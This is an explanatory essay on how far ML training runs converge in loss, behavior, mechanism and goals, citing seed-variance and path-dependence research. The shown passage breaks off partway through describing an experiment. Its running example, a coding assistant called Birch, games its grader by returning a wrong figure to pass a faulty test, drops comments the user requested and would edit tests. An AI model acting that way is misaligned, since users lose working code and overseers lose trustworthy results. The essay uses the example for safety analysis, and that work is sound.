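# Levels at which training outcomes can converge: loss, behavior, mechanism and goals

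## What it means for training runs to converge

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets these weights, usually starting from random values. Each training step feeds the network a batch of examples, measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would reduce the error. The average error is called the loss.

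A language model predicts text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Its loss is usually its average surprise at the next token. If the model gave probability p to the token that in fact came next, its surprise is −log p, which is zero for a certain and correct prediction and grows without limit as p approaches zero. Over a text of N tokens the loss is

L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token t, given all the tokens before it).

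A training run takes a model from a starting point to a finished set of weights. The developer chooses the recipe, which consists of the architecture (how the parts of the network connect), the data, the objective, the order of the training stages, and hyperparameters such as the size of each step. The rest is left to chance, mainly the initial weights and the order in which the data arrive. A random number generator supplies these, and a single number, the seed, determines everything the generator produces. Two runs with the same recipe but different seeds end with different weights.

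Engineers often say that a training run has converged when its loss stops falling. Different runs converge with each other when they produce similar models. A claim that runs converge in this sense must specify how the models are similar, because weights are a poor standard for comparison. Swapping two neurons in a network, along with all their connections, changes the weights but leaves every output unchanged. Any useful comparison therefore looks at something more abstract than the weights, such as loss, behavior on familiar inputs, behavior on unfamiliar inputs, mechanism, or goals.

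### Five levels and one example

Suppose a company trains a coding assistant twice, changing only the random seed. In the first stage, the model learns to predict code and text. The second stage is reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earned a reward. The assistant receives a programming request and writes a patch, and an automatic grader runs tests on the patch and returns a score as the reward. The two finished assistants, Alder and Birch, have different goals, though the company does not know this. Alder aims to help the user, while Birch aims to get a high score from the grader.

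Two runs converge in loss when their average error on the same data is equal, within some stated tolerance. Alder and Birch do, and their test scores match as well. But runs with the same average loss can have different losses on individual tokens. Suppose a text has two tokens, and Alder gives each correct token a probability of 1/2, while Birch gives the first a probability of 1 and the second a probability of 1/4. Alder's losses are then 1 bit and 1 bit, Birch's are 0 bits and 2 bits, and both average 1 bit. Equal test scores can also come from different errors. Two assistants that each solve 90 tasks in 100 may fail on the same ten tasks or have no failures in common.

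On-distribution behavior is what a model does on inputs drawn from the same distribution as its training inputs. Researchers compare this behavior input by input. One measure is disagreement, the share of inputs on which two models give different answers. If the models output probabilities, researchers can use the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only when the two are equal. On ordinary requests, with a clear instruction and sound tests, Alder and Birch write patches that do the same thing. They have little reason to differ, since the patch that helps the user also passes the tests.

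Off-distribution behavior is what a model does on kinds of inputs that training rarely or never contained. For example, suppose faulty tests were rare in training, and a user asks two assistants, Alder and Birch, for a function to compute sales tax, where one of the tests expects a wrong figure. Alder writes the correct function and reports that the test is mistaken, while Birch writes a function that returns the wrong figure and passes the test. The two assistants might still behave identically on another kind of unfamiliar input, such as a programming language that hardly appeared in the training data, so anyone claiming that models converge off-distribution should specify the kind of input.

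The mechanism is the internal computation that turns a network's input into its output, described at a stated level of detail. Researchers often describe it in terms of circuits, which are groups of internal parts that together carry out some step. Described coarsely, Alder and Birch may work identically, since each reads the error message, locates the fault and drafts a repair. A closer description might show that Alder locates faults by tracking the value of each variable from line to line, while Birch matches the code against familiar mistakes. The title of a 2025 talk, *Same features, different encodings*, refers to two such levels of detail. The researchers trained networks on three simple tasks, including recognizing handwritten digits, and produced two courses of learning on each. In one, performance on the training examples and on new ones improved together. In the other, known as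 grokking, the network did well on new examples only after a long period of overtraining. Two networks can pick out the same features of their inputs but encode them differently, and whether that counts as one mechanism or two depends on how detailed the comparison is.

Sameness of mechanism can also be defined without looking inside the network. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow, Dick and colleagues, 2023) defines two models as mechanistically similar if they share invariances to input transformations, meaning that the same changes to the input leave both models' predictions unaffected. For example, if renaming every variable in a program leaves Alder's repair the same but changes Birch's, the two assistants differ in mechanism by this definition. Anyone who can run the models can apply this test. However, it defines mechanism in a way that is rather close to behavior, and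 two quite different circuits could share every invariance tested.

A model's goal, or motive, is what its choices are directed at, as shown by how they would change if its beliefs or options changed. Alder's and Birch's goals can't be told apart on ordinary requests. But suppose the user has asked for thorough comments and both assistants learn that the grader now rewards short code. Alder keeps the comments in its patch, while Birch removes them. If both could edit the tests, Birch would have a reason to do so that Alder lacks. Each of these responses on its own is a behavior, often an off-distribution one. Attributing a goal to a model makes the larger claim that one aim explains its responses across many such changes, including changes nobody has tried.

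The levels from loss to goals do not form a strict ladder in which each rests on the one below. Two assistants can both aim to help the user but use different circuits to find faults, so their goals agree while their mechanisms differ. Conversely, Alder and Birch could have different goals while sharing nearly all their machinery, including a procedure that drafts several patches and picks the one it rates highest. They would differ only in what the rating tracks.

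### Path dependence

Much of the discussion of convergence in AI safety uses the term path dependence. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (Hebbar and Hubinger, 2022) defines it as how strongly a model's behavior depends on the details of its training, including training dynamics, meaning how the model develops during training. Inductive biases are the tendencies that lead training to one solution rather than another when several would fit the data.

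Hebbar and Hubinger describe two extremes. Under maximal path dependence, the circuits that form early determine the final model, vary from run to run, and are never removed by later training. Under minimal path dependence, the order of learning makes no difference. Late training may replace early circuits with better ones, and every run reaches much the same result. Hebbar and Hubinger were mostly agnostic about which extreme is closer to the truth, and wrote partly because they hoped others would run experiments.

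Their definition mentions behavior, but they group a wider range of phenomena under it. They list eight component questions and guess that the answers are correlated, though they say they have no proof. Most of these questions belong to one of three lines of inquiry.

One question is how much the finished models differ when the same training recipe is run several times with different seeds. Hebbar and Hubinger ask this about generalization and internal representations, and, for more capable models, about properties such as deceptiveness and goals. They also ask how the variation is distributed. On five closely related reasoning questions, for example, the models' answers might spread over a continuous range, or each model might answer either "yes" to all five or "no" to all five. In the case of the coding assistants, the company would want to know whether a hundred runs would produce a hundred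 different blends of motive or just two types, Alders and Birches, in some proportion.

A separate question is how sensitive training outcomes are to small changes in the recipe. For example, two laboratories may train language models with broadly the same architecture and approach but differ in all the details of implementation, and we can ask how similar the models' behavior and internal properties will be. The question also covers deliberate early interventions, such as a few special training examples, a little adversarial training (training on inputs chosen to provoke failures), or a small amount of human feedback added to reinforcement learning. A recipe might give the same result under every seed but a different one after a slight change, so low sensitivity to the seed does not settle this question.

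A remaining question is whether a half-trained model predicts the finished one. Hebbar and Hubinger consider a reinforcement learning agent that ends up pursuing the wrong proxy in half of all runs. (A proxy is something that went along with the intended goal during training, as passing tests goes along with working code.) A developer could pause midway and tell which kind of agent is forming if early circuits survive. It would also help if each type of model were stable, so that the effect of a small push in mid-training faded and only a strong push changed the model permanently into another type. But they also describe a case in which two incompatible features, C and D, appear in different runs and look permanent until a later component, E, arises and destroys both. Any safety property that came with C then disappears late in training. They wonder in particular whether efficient, general-purpose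 circuitry could develop late in training and wipe out large parts of what came before.

Their eighth question, which fits none of these groups, is whether the inductive bias has a closed form. This would mean that someone could use the static properties of two candidate networks alone to tell which one training is more likely to produce, for instance by counting each network's parts and favoring the one with fewer. If there is no closed form, the only way to tell is to work out what the network learns first, what it learns next given that, and so on until the end of training.

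The three questions matter to different people. A company that tests Alder and then retrains from the same recipe needs to know whether a different seed would change the result. A rival that copies the recipe from a published description needs to know whether small changes to the recipe would. Anyone who proposes to check a model for bad motives while it is still simple enough to inspect is relying on the half-trained model to predict the finished one. Hebbar and Hubinger note that a single scale of path dependence assumes that the better a half-trained model predicts its own finished form, the worse one run predicts another. They leave open whether this is true. It would fail for a recipe whose runs all follow the same course from beginning to end, since both the half-trained model and another run would then predict the finished model well.

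Later usage is sometimes narrower. Robert Kirk's *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning* (2023) uses "path-dependent" to mean that different random seeds and initializations affect final performance and behavior. This leaves out changes of recipe and prediction from the midpoint.

### The argument over small nudges

The comments under Hebbar and Hubinger's post show how much the answer depends on which question is asked. One commenter was ready to bet that most current architectures show basically no path dependence, because training results replicate so well. Another offered to take the other side and pointed to a small demonstration in which a two-layer network, 500 neurons wide, learns to separate two classes of points in toy data. The user can switch on an L1 regularizer, which adds a penalty to the loss based on the sum of the absolute sizes of the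 weights and so pushes many of them toward zero. Training with the regularizer produced a different decision boundary, the line at which the network switches from one answer to the other, than training without it. When the regularizer was on for about the first 100 steps and then switched off, the network settled on a third boundary and kept it for at least 5,000 further steps.

The same commenter also argued that replication across seeds cannot settle the matter. If 99.9999999999999% of random starting points lead to a single outcome, the chance of any other is one in 10¹⁵, and a developer could try seeds for a lifetime without seeing one. But 10¹⁵ is roughly 2⁵⁰, so picking out the rare outcome takes about 50 bits of selection, equivalent to halving the possibilities 50 times. On this argument, a nudge as simple as a hundred steps with a regularizer can supply that much selection, putting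 the network in a state that random initialization would practically never produce, and ordinary training continues from there.

The respondent conceded nearly all of this, agreeing that a deliberate push of 50 bits could very probably move a network to a different outcome. But the respondent would not call that path dependence, because the path hardly matters across the range of runs that training actually produces.

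The two sides shared a picture of training but disagreed about a word. Adding a stage with a regularizer changes the recipe, whereas the 10¹⁵ figure describes variation between seeds and comes from a thought experiment rather than a measurement of any network. The toy demonstration is real but limited evidence that an early, temporary change of recipe can leave a mark on at least one small network that persists for 5,000 steps. Hebbar and Hubinger allow for cases in which training stops before a late shift, similar to grokking, that could move the network from one apparent final state to another.

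Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside networks), counted the way induction heads form as evidence against path dependence. These components help a language model continue a pattern seen earlier in the same text. They form in a sudden change during training, consistently and at around the same point across a range of model sizes and architectures. Nanda added, as an anecdote, that when they form is very sensitive to exactly how the model encodes the position of each token. A detail of the training recipe can apparently change when a structure forms, even if nearly all models form it.

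Kirk, in the same thread, doubted that one answer would hold for all of machine learning. He thought that some training processes are highly path dependent and others perhaps are not; in reinforcement learning, different seeds often give quite different results. He suggested that it would be more precise to ask about a particular process, and that developers might then choose a process for being more or less path dependent. Hubinger agreed. Another comment gave a reason why reinforcement learning might differ. When a model learns from a fixed body of text, its behavior doesn't affect what it reads next. In reinforcement learning, its behavior helps generate the data and rewards that train it, so an early accident can reinforce itself. If Birch discovers early on that it can pass a test without doing the work, later training can build on that trick.

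Whether training runs converge also depends on what is being compared. One commenter proposed "low path-dependence for loss, moderate-to-high for specific representations and behaviours", and cited an experiment with the language model BERT. On this view, an optimist who sees results replicate and a pessimist who sees models differ may both be reporting accurately, because the optimist is describing loss and the pessimist is describing representations or behaviours. The proposal is a guess supported by a single citation, but it rightly gives a separate answer for each level.

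Kirk pointed out that low path dependence is also harder to establish than high path dependence. A single input can show that two models differ, but showing that they are equivalent requires agreement on basically all inputs. Since their weights will almost certainly not be identical, the equivalence has to hold at some higher level of abstraction. As a modest start, Nanda suggested comparing models that researchers at Stanford had released. These came from five runs of the small and medium versions of GPT-2, an early language model, with different seeds and 600 snapshots from training. One could feed the same text to a pair of these models, plot the log probabilities they give to each next token against each other, and check the outliers for anything that one model can do and the other cannot. Repeating this on snapshots from halfway through training would show whether an ability found in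 only one of the models at that point had appeared in the other by the end.

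## Loss and behavior on the training distribution

Repeated runs of the same language-model training recipe usually end with almost the same loss. *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026) cites a 2020 estimate by Kaplan and colleagues that changing the seed moves the loss by roughly 0.02 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). More recent measurements are lower. In *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026), runs that differed only in seed had losses with a standard deviation of 0.0027 at the best hyperparameters. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports results for 1.5-billion-parameter models trained on three different randomly drawn pools of a billion tokens each. The final losses were all close to 3, and their standard deviation across the pools was between 0.0002 and 0.0032, depending on the hyperparameters.

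Few researchers can afford to repeat a large run to see what changes. The distillation researchers used one seed per configuration because each extra seed would have multiplied the cost of the whole study, and they note that scaling studies normally do the same. Most of the evidence on repeated runs therefore comes from small models.

### Runs that fail

Some runs end far from the rest. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) trained a small language model eight times on the same web text, changing only the initial weights and the data order. The model used the GPT-2 small architecture, and the training recipe was ordinary. Oskin reports the results as perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss in nats. A model with a perplexity of 19 is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among 19 equally likely tokens. LAMBADA tests whether a model can supply the last word of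 a passage.

| Seed | Perplexity | Loss (nats) | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.00 | 2.944 | 0.267 |
| 2 | 19.02 | 2.945 | 0.248 |
| 3 | 19.09 | 2.949 | 0.274 |
| 4 | 19.10 | 2.950 | 0.272 |
| 5 | 19.65 | 2.978 | 0.258 |
| 6 | 21.62 | 3.074 | 0.209 |
| 7 | 24.39 | 3.194 | 0.214 |
| 8 | 39.51 | 3.677 | 0.152 |

The four best runs have losses within about 0.005 nats of each other, and the fifth is still close. The other three are 0.13, 0.25 and 0.73 nats worse than the best, and Oskin excluded them from the main analysis. Among the five good runs, loss doesn't predict the LAMBADA score. Seed 2, for example, has the second-best loss and the worst score. Oskin treats the spread in scores as noise from the seed and the test.

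Three failures in eight is a high rate, and it comes from a single training recipe. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) found two in fifty. It combined 45 new models with five existing ones, giving ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. All fifty were trained on the Pile, about 300 billion tokens of English text, and the seed controlled both the initial weights and the make-up of the batches. Accuracy on standard tests was generally consistent across seeds, except for seeds 3 and 4 at the largest size, whose test scores fell outside the normal range and whose loss jumped suddenly during training.

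The two bad runs showed signs of trouble in their weights before their scores dropped. Van der Wal and colleagues summarized the weights of each snapshot with statistics such as their average size and spread, then fitted a model that sorted the snapshots into five states. Healthy runs passed through the states in a fixed order. The two outliers left one state too early, skipped the next and later slipped back. The researchers needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict final performance reliably, so their results don't settle Hebbar and Hubinger's question about whether a half-trained model predicts the finished one.

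Failures of this kind show up in the loss, so a developer can spot and discard these runs. The models that people compare and deploy have usually passed that filter, which makes them look more alike than the full set of runs would.

### What equal loss fixes

Suppose Alder and Birch, the two coding assistants, have equal loss on the same text. To see how much their predictions can still differ, write q for the true distribution of the next token in some context and p for a model's prediction. The model's expected surprise splits into two parts:

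−Σ q log p = −Σ q log q + Σ q log(q/p).

The term −Σ q log q on the right is the entropy of the data, the surprise that would remain even for a perfect predictor. For example, a programmer may choose arbitrarily between "i" and "j" for a loop variable, and a model can do no better than assign each name its true probability. The other term is the KL divergence from the data to the model. The loss is the sum of these two terms, averaged over contexts. Training can reduce only the KL part, which is called the excess loss, ε.

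A small excess keeps a model close to the data in a second sense. The total variation distance between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. It is 0 when the predictions are identical and 1 when they have no token in common. Pinsker's inequality gives an upper limit on it, with KL in nats:

TV(q, p) ≤ √(KL / 2).

If two models both lie near the data, they must lie near each other, since the distance from Alder to Birch can't exceed the distance from Alder to the data plus the distance from the data to Birch. This holds in every context. It survives averaging because the mean of several square roots is never larger than the square root of the mean. So, over contexts drawn from the training distribution,

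average TV(p₁, p₂) ≤ √(ε₁ / 2) + √(ε₂ / 2).

With an excess of 0.02 nats each, each term is √0.01 = 0.1, and the bound is 0.2. With an excess of 0.1 nats each, each term is √0.05 ≈ 0.22, and the bound is about 0.45. Once both excesses reach 0.5 nats, the bound is 1 and no longer excludes any possible value.

Nobody knows the entropy of ordinary text or code, so nobody knows the excess loss. Oskin's best run had a loss of 2.944 nats. If the entropy of that web text were 2.924, the excess would be 0.02, and any other run with the same loss would have to make similar predictions. If the entropy were 2.444, the excess would be 0.5, and the other run could make very different predictions. Equal losses therefore show that two models are equally far from the data, but not how far or in which direction.

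For example, suppose four variable names are equally common at some point in a program. Alder gives them probabilities of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, while Birch gives them 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4. Each has a loss of 1.609 nats, which exceeds the entropy of 1.386 by 0.223. Their losses are equal, but the distance between their predictions is 0.6, close to the inequality's limit of 0.67.

Even a tight bound would only constrain an average. Suppose one context in a thousand is of a kind where the right token is certain, and Birch gives that token a probability of 1%. Birch's extra surprise in those contexts is about 4.6 nats, but this raises the overall loss by just 0.0046, which is about the size of the differences between good seeds. A serious and consistent fault in a rare situation can therefore affect the loss no more than an ordinary change of seed. The average also covers only contexts like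 those in training, so it doesn't constrain behavior on other inputs, just as equal reward is compatible with both Alder's motive and Birch's.

### Measuring the difference by averaging models

There is a way round the unknown entropy, which is to compare two models with their own average instead of with the truth. Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, do this for models that predict a number and whose loss is the mean squared error (MSE). They define disagreement D as the average squared difference between the two models' predictions. If f̄ is the model that outputs the mean of the two, then

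D = 2 × (MSE(f₁) + MSE(f₂) − 2 × MSE(f̄)).

Suppose two models each have an error of 10 and their average has an error of 9. Then D is 2 × (20 − 18) = 4. Bounding D using each model's distance from the truth, as in the Pinsker argument, would show only that D is at most 40. Much of each model's error may be noise that no model could predict, and that noise cancels out of the formula.

Eaton and colleagues use the identity to prove that some kinds of training must produce models that agree. Two neural networks of size n, placed side by side, form a network of size 2n that can output their average. If the best possible error at size 2n is barely lower than at size n, averaging two near-best networks of size n can't reduce the error much, so they must make nearly the same predictions. The guarantee requires no assumption about noise, but it does require training to find nearly the best network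 of the given size, which real training may not do.

Something similar holds for language models. An ensemble can average the log probabilities of several runs and rescale the result so that the probabilities add up to 1. At every context, the ensemble's surprise is its members' mean surprise minus an amount that doesn't depend on which token comes next. That amount is exactly the mean KL divergence from the ensemble to its members. So the reduction in loss from averaging measures how much the runs differ, whatever the entropy.

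In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) averaged runs in this way to make better use of scarce data, not to measure convergence. They trained models with 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens for 16 passes. Across three seeds, their estimate of the lowest loss a single model could reach varied by at most 0.02 nats. From their fitted curves, they estimated a loss of about 3.60 nats for a single run and 3.34 for an ensemble of unlimited size. By the identity above, the runs therefore differ from their average by about 0.26 nats of KL divergence, roughly thirteen times the variation across seeds. Averaging runs that differed only in their initial weights, or only in their data order, gave most of the same benefit.

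The result also gives a lower bound on the excess loss. Some predictor can apparently reach a loss of 3.34, so a single run at 3.60 is at least 0.26 above the entropy, and the Pinsker bound between two such runs is no tighter than 0.72. The result also counts against applying the guarantee for neural networks here. An ensemble of three runs already had a loss below 3.43, the limit that the fitted curve gives for a single model of any size. Three networks side by side amount to one larger network, so a single large network trained in the usual way must have ended well above the lowest loss it could have reached.

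The effect may be unusually large in this setting because each run made sixteen passes over a small body of text and so could overfit in its own way. Models that see fresh text throughout training might differ less from one another. Still, the experiment shows that models can match in loss and differ considerably in other ways.

### Classifiers that are equally accurate

A classifier gives one answer per input, so two classifiers can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. If each gets 5% of inputs wrong, they can disagree on anywhere from 0 to 10% of inputs. They disagree on 10% if they get entirely different inputs wrong, and on none if they give the same wrong answers to the same inputs.

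In practice, the disagreement rate often falls near the middle of its possible range. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and found that two runs disagree about as often as either is wrong. With 10,000 training images and different initial weights, the average test error was 33.7% and the average disagreement was 30.7%. With only the data order changed, the figures were 33.5% and 30.2%. Nakkiran and Bansal had found in 2020 that the two rates were nearly equal for models trained on separate data. The result for identical data was surprising because one would expect shared data to produce shared mistakes.

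Jiang and colleagues prove that, on average over pairs of runs, the rate at which two runs disagree equals their error rate if the runs are calibrated as a group. A group of networks trained with different seeds is calibrated if, among all the inputs that 80% of them call "cat" and 20% call "dog", 80% really are cats, and likewise for every other share of the vote. Two randomly chosen networks disagree on such an input with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. The average error rate on these inputs is also 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, because 80% are cats, which 20% of the networks get wrong, and 20% are dogs, which 80% get wrong. For any share s, both quantities equal 2s(1 − s), so they also match over all inputs.

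The theorem doesn't explain why networks should be calibrated in this way, and Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, think this limits its use. The result was attractive partly because disagreement needs no labels, so a developer could estimate a model's error on new data by training it twice. But checking the calibration on that data requires labels, which makes the method circular. Kirsch and Gal also found that, even on familiar data, calibration gets worse as the members of the group disagree more, which is when a developer would want to rely on it. Jiang and colleagues accept that without labels one has to know in advance that calibration holds, though they think this is probably safe to assume on familiar data.

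When the disagreement rate between two runs equals their error rate, their behavior has only partly converged. If two runs on a two-class task each have a 5% error and disagree on 5% of inputs, they are both wrong on 2.5% of inputs, and each is wrong alone on another 2.5%. Half of one run's mistakes would therefore be absent from the other, which would have just as many new ones.

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, argues that differences between runs matter less than they seem to. The title of an earlier version called the variance harmless, but the revised title drops that word. Jordan trained a small network on CIFAR-10 60,000 times with different seeds. Accuracy averaged 94.42%, and the best run beat the worst by 1.4 percentage points, a large gap for that benchmark. But when Jordan split the test images into two halves, the runs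 in the top quarter on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other, so nearly all of the apparent difference in quality was luck with a particular set of test images. Across runs, accuracy on the test set had a standard deviation of 0.15 points, whereas Jordan estimates that the standard deviation of true accuracy, over all the images that could have been in the test, is only about 0.03.

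According to Jordan, every run ends with nearly the same score because a run's errors on different images are close to independent and average out over thousands of images. For one pair of images, about 36.2% of the runs classified the first correctly, 60.7% the second, and 21.8% both, close to the 22.0% that independence would predict.

Jordan also shows that some spread is unavoidable. If a two-class recipe is calibrated in the sense above and true accuracy hardly varies, the variance of the test error is about the error rate divided by twice the number of test examples. With a 5% error rate and 10,000 test examples, the standard deviation is about 0.16 percentage points.

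This makes the variance harmless to someone who only wants an accurate classifier, and they have no reason to train it ten times and keep the best one. But the same experiment is strong evidence against convergence on individual inputs, because whether the network classifies an image correctly depends on the seed for many images. If the classifier screened loan applications, two equally accurate runs would turn down different people. The finding about averages also has exceptions. When Jordan adapted BERT-Large to a small language task 1,000 times, the true accuracy varied by about 2.1 points, ten times as much as for the smaller BERT-Base. The variation was also larger on test images unlike the training images.

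### Language models trained with different seeds

PolyPythias models with similar scores also differed in their answers. Van der Wal and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, to compare each model's answers on multiple-choice tests with those of the seed-0 model of the same size. Agreement peaked at about 0.7 early in training, around step 1,000, then fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. On a test with four equally popular options, a kappa of 0.5 would mean the same answer on about 62% of questions. The early peak may mean little, since the researchers suspect that all the models were defaulting to the same wrong answers at that stage.

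Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-token predictions of the same models. For each of the five sizes, they took five of the ten seeds, at snapshots from the untrained network up to step 128,000. They ran every snapshot on 4,662 tokens from the Pile's test set. At each token they computed the KL divergence from one run's full next-token distribution to another's, then averaged over pairs of runs and over tokens. A smaller average means more convergence.

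They prefer this measure to the correlations that earlier work used, which can understate or overstate how similar two models are. Two untrained networks make almost identical predictions because both are nearly uniform, but the correlation is near zero because the small deviations from uniform are random. Two models that rank tokens in the same order but with very different confidence can have a correlation near one.

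Convergence did not increase steadily. The researchers found four phases:

| Training steps | How the runs compare | What the models are learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Little change | Almost nothing; predictions stay near uniform |
| 16 to 256 | Quickly become more alike | How common each token is, regardless of context |
| 256 to 2,000 | Quickly become less alike | How to use context |
| 2,000 onward | Larger models slowly become more alike again | How to use longer contexts, as induction heads form |

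The loss kept falling throughout. Between steps 256 and 2,000, every run's predictions moved closer to the data but further from those of the other runs. The bound derived above permits this because the excess loss is large early in training, so runs with the same loss can still make very different predictions. The runs agree at step 256 because they have all learned the same simple statistic, the frequency of each token, and they diverge when each begins to use context in its own way.

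Size matters most in the last phase. Runs of the larger models became more alike again, and the larger the model, the faster this happened. Runs of the smallest models hardly converged at all, and finished about as far apart as they had been before training. If the trend continued to much larger models, runs of a frontier model might end very close together, but the largest model tested had 410 million parameters, too few to settle the question. The results may even understate the trend, because the five seeds included seed 3, one of the two bad runs at the largest size, so four of the ten pairs at that size involve a run that went wrong.

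The averages hide large differences between tokens. In a ranked list of examples, the divergence was only 0.01 where the next token was the word ending "ptions", about 0.41 in the middle, and 2.87 for a capitalized "LEY". The runs ended with high agreement on frequent tokens and function words, such as "the" and "of", and much lower agreement on nouns and other content words. They agreed strongly where they could predict the next token almost with certainty, but among less predictable tokens, the degree of difficulty had little effect on agreement.

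Where the next token was rare, the runs were less alike after training than before it. They were alike at the start only because none had learned anything, and each then learned something different about rare tokens. Like the rare contexts in the earlier arithmetic, rare tokens contribute little to the average loss, so training puts little pressure on each run to get them exactly right, and similar losses don't reveal the differences that remain.

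Fehlauer and colleagues also found similar phases when they asked the models to pick the grammatical sentence out of a pair. They saw the later divergence and reconvergence in MultiBERT, a set of models that fill in missing words instead of predicting the next one, but no snapshots exist from the earliest steps. The limits they list include a small text sample, all of it in English. They also note that the training steps were still growing in size during the early phases, which may explain part of what they saw.

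### Models from different developers

Models from different companies choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict, even though they differ in data, architecture and recipe as well as seed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured this on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, one with 71 models and one with 349. Accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are right, so Kim, Garg and colleagues counted only the questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On the smaller leaderboard, the two models picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among the three wrong options. On the larger one, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

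Models from the same company shared more of their errors, as did models with the same architecture. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers allowed for company and architecture. One model from Google and one from Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed. The researchers knew of no public connection between the two models, though an undisclosed one would be an obvious explanation.

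These figures aren't directly comparable to the kappa of 0.5 between PolyPythias seeds. The small models were near chance on some of the harder tests, and kappa covers all answers, while the leaderboard figures cover only shared errors. But the increase with accuracy is in the same direction as the effect of size that Fehlauer and colleagues found.

How surprising the agreement is depends on the baseline. Random choice among the wrong options is a weak baseline because some wrong answers are much more plausible than others, so two models with nothing else in common will often choose the same one. An error in the answer key would have the same effect. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that conclusions about excess agreement can change drastically with the baseline and the set of models compared. Adjusting for the difficulty of each question reduces the apparent excess, but with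 only a few models, the adjustment can remove all of it and hide a real resemblance. Some of the excess remains under a stricter test. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites work in which models from different providers chose the same wrong answer more often than chance, with chance calculated separately for each pair.

The baseline matters even more for forecasts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions about events whose outcomes were known. Each error is the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 or 0. Any two models' errors on a question therefore include the same outcome, and that alone creates a correlation. If half the questions resolve "yes" and two models make unrelated forecasts with a standard deviation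 of 0.22, the correlation between their errors is 0.84. The reported figures are therefore poor evidence that the models produce their forecasts in similar ways. The paper also reports signs that some answers had leaked into the training data.

Open-ended writing raises the same difficulty. Jiang and colleagues argued in 2025 that language models were turning into an "Artificial Hivemind" whose members give similar responses to the same request. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) objects that they compared these responses with responses to different requests, which would be less similar anyway. A fairer comparison is with responses to the same request that express different ideas. The original responses still passed the threshold for high similarity two to three times as often as these did, so the shared request explains only part of the resemblance.

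Shared errors make models less reliable at checking one another. Kim, Garg and colleagues had models grade other models' answers, with each grader's own answers as the key. Each grader overrated models that were less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. The inflation was largest for models from the grader's own company, but it also occurred for other companies' models. A developer who uses another company's model as an independent reviewer can therefore expect it to miss some of the errors that the developer's own model makes.

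## Behavior on new kinds of input

Two models that give the same answer to almost every familiar input can still disagree on most inputs of a new kind. How much they can disagree depends on how much the new inputs differ from the familiar ones.

Let p(x) be the probability of meeting input x in data like the training data, and q(x) the probability of meeting it in a new setting. Let S be the set of inputs on which the two models give different answers, and d the share of familiar inputs that fall in S. If no input is more than w times as likely in the new setting as in the old, then q(x) ≤ w·p(x) for every x. Adding this up over all the inputs in S gives

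disagreement on new inputs = Σ q(x) ≤ w × Σ p(x) = w·d.

Suppose Alder and Birch disagree on d = 0.1% of ordinary requests, and the new setting makes no request more than w = 100 times as likely. They then disagree on at most 10% of the new requests. They reach this limit if every request they disagree on becomes 100 times as likely. For example, suppose they disagree only on requests with faulty tests, which were one in a thousand during training. If one in ten of a customer's requests has a faulty test, they will disagree on 10% of that customer's requests.

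At w = 1,000 the bound reaches 100% and rules nothing out. If training never included requests with a faulty test, p(x) is zero for those requests, no finite w is large enough, and there is no bound. Alder and Birch could then disagree on every request with a faulty test even while agreeing on every familiar request.

Statisticians use the same ratio, q(x)/p(x), to estimate a single model's error in a new setting from old data. This works because the expected loss on new inputs equals the average, over old inputs, of the loss times the ratio, an identity that *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) relies on. The bound above follows if the loss is defined as 1 where two models disagree and 0 elsewhere. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) states that the method needs every input possible in the new setting to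 have had at least some minimum probability in the old one. If the old data leave out some of the new inputs, even unlimited old data may not give the right estimate without further assumptions.

For language models, w is usually enormous. If a new style of writing makes each token of a 100-token request 10% more likely, the whole request becomes 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 14,000, times as likely. A developer can get a smaller w by sorting requests into broad kinds, such as those with and without faulty tests. The developer must then assume that, within each kind, the models disagree equally often in both settings.

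### One hundred fine-tunings of BERT

An early experiment by McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, showed how large the gap can be. They fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times, where fine-tuning means training an already trained model further, usually on a narrower task. The task was to decide whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it, or does neither. Every run started from the same pretrained BERT and used the same examples from the MNLI dataset. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the initial weights of a small classifier on top of BERT.

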